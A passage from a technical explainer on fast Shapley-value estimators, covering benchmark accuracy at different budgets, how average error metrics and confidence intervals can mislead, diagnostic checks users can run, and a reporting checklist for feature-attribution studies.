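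The retrained generators could also supply a residual correction, with the stand-in game as the surrogate. Because their worths come from the original game, the correction would remove the stand-in's part of the bias on average, but it would add some random error. For the 20 contributors in CIFAR-20, a simple unbiased correction based on 100 retrained generators would give each share a standard error of roughly 2 per cent of the range of worths. The average share is itself only 5 per cent of that range if the contributors divide a total about as large as the range. The correction is therefore worthwhile only if the stand-in has shifted the shares by more than about 2 per cent of the range.

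## Measuring how wrong a fast estimate is

Measuring the error of an estimate requires the true Shapley values, which fast methods are designed to avoid computing. Researchers therefore test these methods on games they can solve exactly. Users whose games are too large to solve exactly must rely on partial checks, each of which detects only some kinds of error.

### Where benchmarks get their true values

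The most general approach is to evaluate every coalition. Thies and colleagues, whose benchmark covers 54 datasets, do this only for games with up to 25 players. A 25-player game already has 33.6 million coalitions.

In benchmarks with larger games, the model being explained is usually made of decision trees. If absent features take fixed baseline values, the model's game is a sum of leaf games, like that of a tree surrogate, and the same formula gives the exact shares, even for 101 players. If there are several background records, the exact shares are the averages over those records.

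Researchers can also build a game from randomly chosen interaction terms and compute the exact Shapley values directly from those terms. Thies and colleagues include such games, but the results depend on which interactions the designer allows.

### Results at different budgets

Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues compared estimators on eight games with 14 to 101 players, using 30 randomly selected predictions per game and about 100 evaluations per player. OddSHAP had the best average rank, 1.50. RegressionMSR, which corrects a tree surrogate, averaged 2.62, and Leverage SHAP averaged 3.25. The tree surrogate without a correction averaged 5.00, slightly better than the 5.62 for sampling joining orders. The table shows each method's mean squared error as a multiple of Leverage SHAP's.

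| Game | Players | Model explained | OddSHAP | Corrected trees | Uncorrected trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 14 | Neural network | 0.60 | 0.40 | 4.7 |
| Real estate | 15 | Trees | 0.0015 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| Images | 16 | Neural network | 0.37 | 0.29 | 1.3 |
| Cancer | 30 | Trees | 0.13 | 9.4 | 13 |
| Synthetic (IL60) | 60 | Trees | 0.06 | 0.37 | 1.9 |
| Synthetic (CG60) | 60 | Trees | 0.25 | 3.0 | 12 |
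| Health survey | 79 | Trees | 0.09 | 0.39 | 1.1 |
| Crime | 101 | Trees | 0.17 | 0.75 | 7.1 |

The correction improved the tree surrogate in all eight games. On the film reviews, where the players are the words of a text, it reduced the error from 0.00036 to 0.000031. It helped much less on the cancer data, where Leverage SHAP, which fits only a linear function, had about a tenth of the corrected trees' error. One plausible reason is that paired regression handles interactions between two players exactly, while trees have to learn them from the sample.

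*Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* reports the opposite result for breast cancer data with the same 30 features, where the corrected trees had a third of Leverage SHAP's error. That test explained a random forest instead of boosted trees, used one baseline instead of 50 background records, and allowed 1,200 evaluations instead of 2,281. The dataset alone therefore does not determine which method is best.

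The same paper compares methods on eight datasets at 40 evaluations per player. It measures relative squared error, which is the sum of the squared errors divided by the sum of the squared true shares. The average error was 0.00014 for the corrected trees, 0.00046 for Leverage SHAP, 0.00088 for KernelSHAP and 0.00148 for joining orders. Two datasets, bike sharing and breast cancer, account for about four fifths of Leverage SHAP's total error and an even larger part of the trees' total, so the 3.4-fold difference between the two methods' averages mostly reflects those datasets. On the other six, the trees' error ranged from 280 times smaller than Leverage SHAP's to 1.5 times larger.

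A ranking of methods is useful only if it comes with a budget, because the order reverses at very small budgets. With up to about five evaluations per player, the uncorrected tree method ProxySPEX beat KernelSHAP, which beat the corrected trees. At 100 evaluations per player, the uncorrected trees were less accurate than Leverage SHAP in seven of the eight games in the table.

These comparisons count evaluations, not computing time. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues also simulated evaluations lasting from a thousandth of a second to one second, and OddSHAP kept its lead even at the fastest setting. Independent tests would still be valuable, because the three benchmarks share an author and the new method comes first overall in each.

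### Does tree-based truth favour tree surrogates?

*Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators* explains neural networks in its four games with fewer than 30 players and random forests in its four larger ones. All its evidence about large games thus comes from models that might suit its method. A tree surrogate of similar size could represent a tree model's game perfectly, but a neural network's game may have no such compact form.

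However, the results don't show such an advantage. On average, Leverage SHAP's error was 3.8 times that of the corrected trees on the neural networks and 2.7 times on the random forests. In the other benchmark, the corrected trees ranked first in both neural-network games but only fourth, sixth and third in three of the six tree games. Linear surrogates stopped improving with larger samples on both kinds of model, while tree surrogates kept improving.

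This evidence isn't conclusive, because the neural-network games are also the small ones. In a 12-player game, 40 evaluations per player cover 12 per cent of all coalitions, which makes the game easier to learn. A cleaner test would be to train a neural network and a random forest on the same 15 or so features and compare the estimators on both.

Thies and colleagues acknowledge that tree-based games may favour their tree surrogate. They respond with tests on transformers, graph neural networks and synthetic games, where their method kept its advantage. But ProxySPEX, one of its main competitors, also uses trees, so beating it is weak evidence that trees are the right kind of surrogate.

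Testing against true values from tree models clearly favours methods that ignore interactions among many players, because shallow trees cannot create them. In the table's cancer game, the fixed design that assumes no interactions among five or more players had less than a sixth of OddSHAP's error. On the film reviews, which use a neural network, its error was about 35 times OddSHAP's, so the cancer result alone would lead someone to the wrong method.

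### What an average error leaves out

Three estimates for the three-player game can have the same squared error and lead to different conclusions:

| | A | B | C | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True shares | 8 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Right order and signs | 7 | 5 | 3 | 6 |
| A and B in the wrong order | 7 | 8 | 0 | 6 |
| C with the wrong sign | 9 | 7 | −1 | 6 |

All three satisfy efficiency, so checking the sum would not distinguish them either.

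In a large game, a small average error can make the estimates of small shares meaningless. Suppose ten players have shares of 10 each and forty have shares of 0.05 each. The corrected trees had an average relative squared error of 0.000135 at 40 evaluations per player. In this game, that corresponds to a typical error of 0.052 per player if the errors are spread evenly. The ten large shares are then accurate to about half a per cent, but if the errors are roughly normal, about one in six of the small players will appear to have a negative share.

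Averaging over predictions can also hide large errors. For Leverage SHAP on the crime data, the mean squared error was 0.75, but the median was 0.27 and three quarters of the predictions had errors below 0.58. A few predictions with large errors raised the mean, and a user explaining one of them would get a much less accurate estimate than the median suggests. Average ranks, by contrast, ignore the size of the difference between methods. OddSHAP lost to the corrected trees by a factor of 1.3 on the images, which counts as one place, and won by a factor of 70 on the cancer data, which counts as only four.

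Benchmarks also score every method against the same v, so they cannot show whether v was the right game. For the lender with two identical columns, the marginal credits are 10 and 0, and the conditional credits are 5 and 5. An exact calculation of the marginal credits has zero error in a benchmark based on the marginal game. Against the conditional credits, its relative squared error is 1, more than 7,000 times the corrected trees' average. If the user needed the conditional credits, a better estimator of the marginal ones would make almost no difference.

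### Checks that users can run

| Check | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs and confidence intervals | Variance | Every kind of bias, and a wrong v |
| Fit on held-out coalitions | Misspecification | A wrong v |
| Agreement of two unlike methods | Bias in one of them | Bias they share, and a wrong v |
| Exact computation on a reduced game | Estimator bias and software errors | Problems that appear only in the full game |
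| A second partition | Effects of grouping | Effects that happen to cancel |
| A second value function | Dependence on the choice of v | Which v is right |

Repeated runs can produce a narrow confidence interval around a wrong number. If someone measures A and B only after C has trained them, 10,000 random joining orders give A about 8.5, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 8.41 to 8.59. That interval excludes A's true share of 8. C receives 0 in every order, so its interval has zero width, although its true share is 1.

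Checking whether an estimate settles as the budget grows has the same limitation. The program that draws pairs too often without correcting for it also produces an estimate that settles, but on the wrong shares.

The interval can also be wrong, because its width is calculated from how much the sampled contributions vary. Take the earlier 50-player game in which one player adds 10, but only to coalitions of fewer than five others. In 20 random joining orders, there is a 12 per cent chance that at least five others come before that player every time. All 20 contributions are then zero, so the interval has zero width and misses the player's Shapley value of 1. The bound of Maleki and colleagues avoids this by using the known range of the contributions, but with 20 orders it gives an interval of about 3 in either direction.

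**Held-out coalitions.** Testing a surrogate requires coalitions that the fit did not use, because its errors on its training data are usually too small.

However, a bad fit doesn't prove that the shares are wrong, as the additive regression shows. Only the odd part of a game affects the shares, so a better test is whether the surrogate predicts the difference between a coalition's worth and its complement's. A more direct test is to estimate the residual correction. If a player's correction is several standard errors from zero, the surrogate's share for that player was probably wrong.

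Agreement between two estimation methods is informative only if they could have disagreed. On the same paired sample, KernelSHAP and a polynomial with all pairwise terms always return identical shares, even when those shares are wrong. Comparing sampled joining orders with a tree surrogate is a better test, because the sampling estimate is unbiased and the surrogate has little variance.

When two methods disagree, Sarpong and Commey recommend first checking that they explain the same output, in terms of the same features, with the same value function and baseline. The next step is to compare each method with a reference run at a higher budget. Only a disagreement that remains after these steps is between the methods themselves. Many reported disagreements fail the first check because the methods were computing different quantities.

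One way to measure the error is to fix most players as present or absent, solve the reduced game among the rest exactly, and compare the result with the fast method's estimate for the same game. With twelve free players, the exact solution requires 4,096 evaluations. This is a good way to find software defaults that distort the shares. For example, the SHAP library has a default setting that keeps only ten players. It would give two players zero in a twelve-player test, but would go unnoticed in a ten-player test.

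The reduced game tests the method, not the original shares. A and B get 7 and 5 if C is absent and 8.5 and 6.5 if C is present, whereas their shares in the full game are 8 and 6.

If the conclusions change when the players are grouped differently, they depend on the grouping. A quick version of this test separates each player in turn and merges all the others into one. The separate player's value is the average of what it adds when joining first and when joining last. If no interaction involves more than two players, these values add up to the correct total. In the example they sum to 16.5 instead of 15, so larger interactions must exist and the grouping can matter. For 50 players, the test takes 100 evaluations besides the full coalition. A matching sum is weaker evidence that there are no larger interactions, because positive and negative ones can cancel.

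**A second value function.** Computing both marginal and conditional shares shows whether a conclusion depends on which is used, but not which is right for the purpose. If v is a fast stand-in for a slower game, it is useful to compare it with some worths from the slower game. A few worths may not be enough to reveal a problem. In the example with the trained pair, only AB differs, so checking one randomly chosen coalition has a one-in-eight chance of finding the difference.

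### A reporting checklist

Readers of a published result usually cannot run these checks themselves, so they depend on what its authors report. In July 2026, Sarpong and Commey proposed a ten-item checklist for studies that divide a model's prediction among its features. They do not present it as an agreed standard.

| Part | What to report |
|---|---|
| The question | 1. The model and the output explained; 2. what counts as a feature, including any grouping; 3. the baseline or reference data |
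| The method | 4. The value function; 5. how the method chooses coalitions; 6. which axioms it satisfies; 7. the budget, random seeds, variance and convergence |
| The evidence | 8. A sanity check, such as whether the shares change when the model's parameters are randomised; 9. a measure of faithfulness or stability; 10. known failure modes |

Item 7 covers the random error, while items 2, 3 and 4 identify the game. One of Sarpong and Commey's examples shows why both are necessary. For an exact calculation on a credit-risk model, they report no sampling error under item 7. But under item 10 they warn that income and the debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71, which affects how the chosen value function credits these two features.

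The checklist has no separate item for surrogate bias. Item 7 covers the approximation error budget, but a study could report its seeds and a small variance there without mentioning that its surrogate fits badly. For a surrogate method, the entry should also include the error on held-out coalitions, whether the method corrects the residual, and, if so, whether it uses separate samples to do so.
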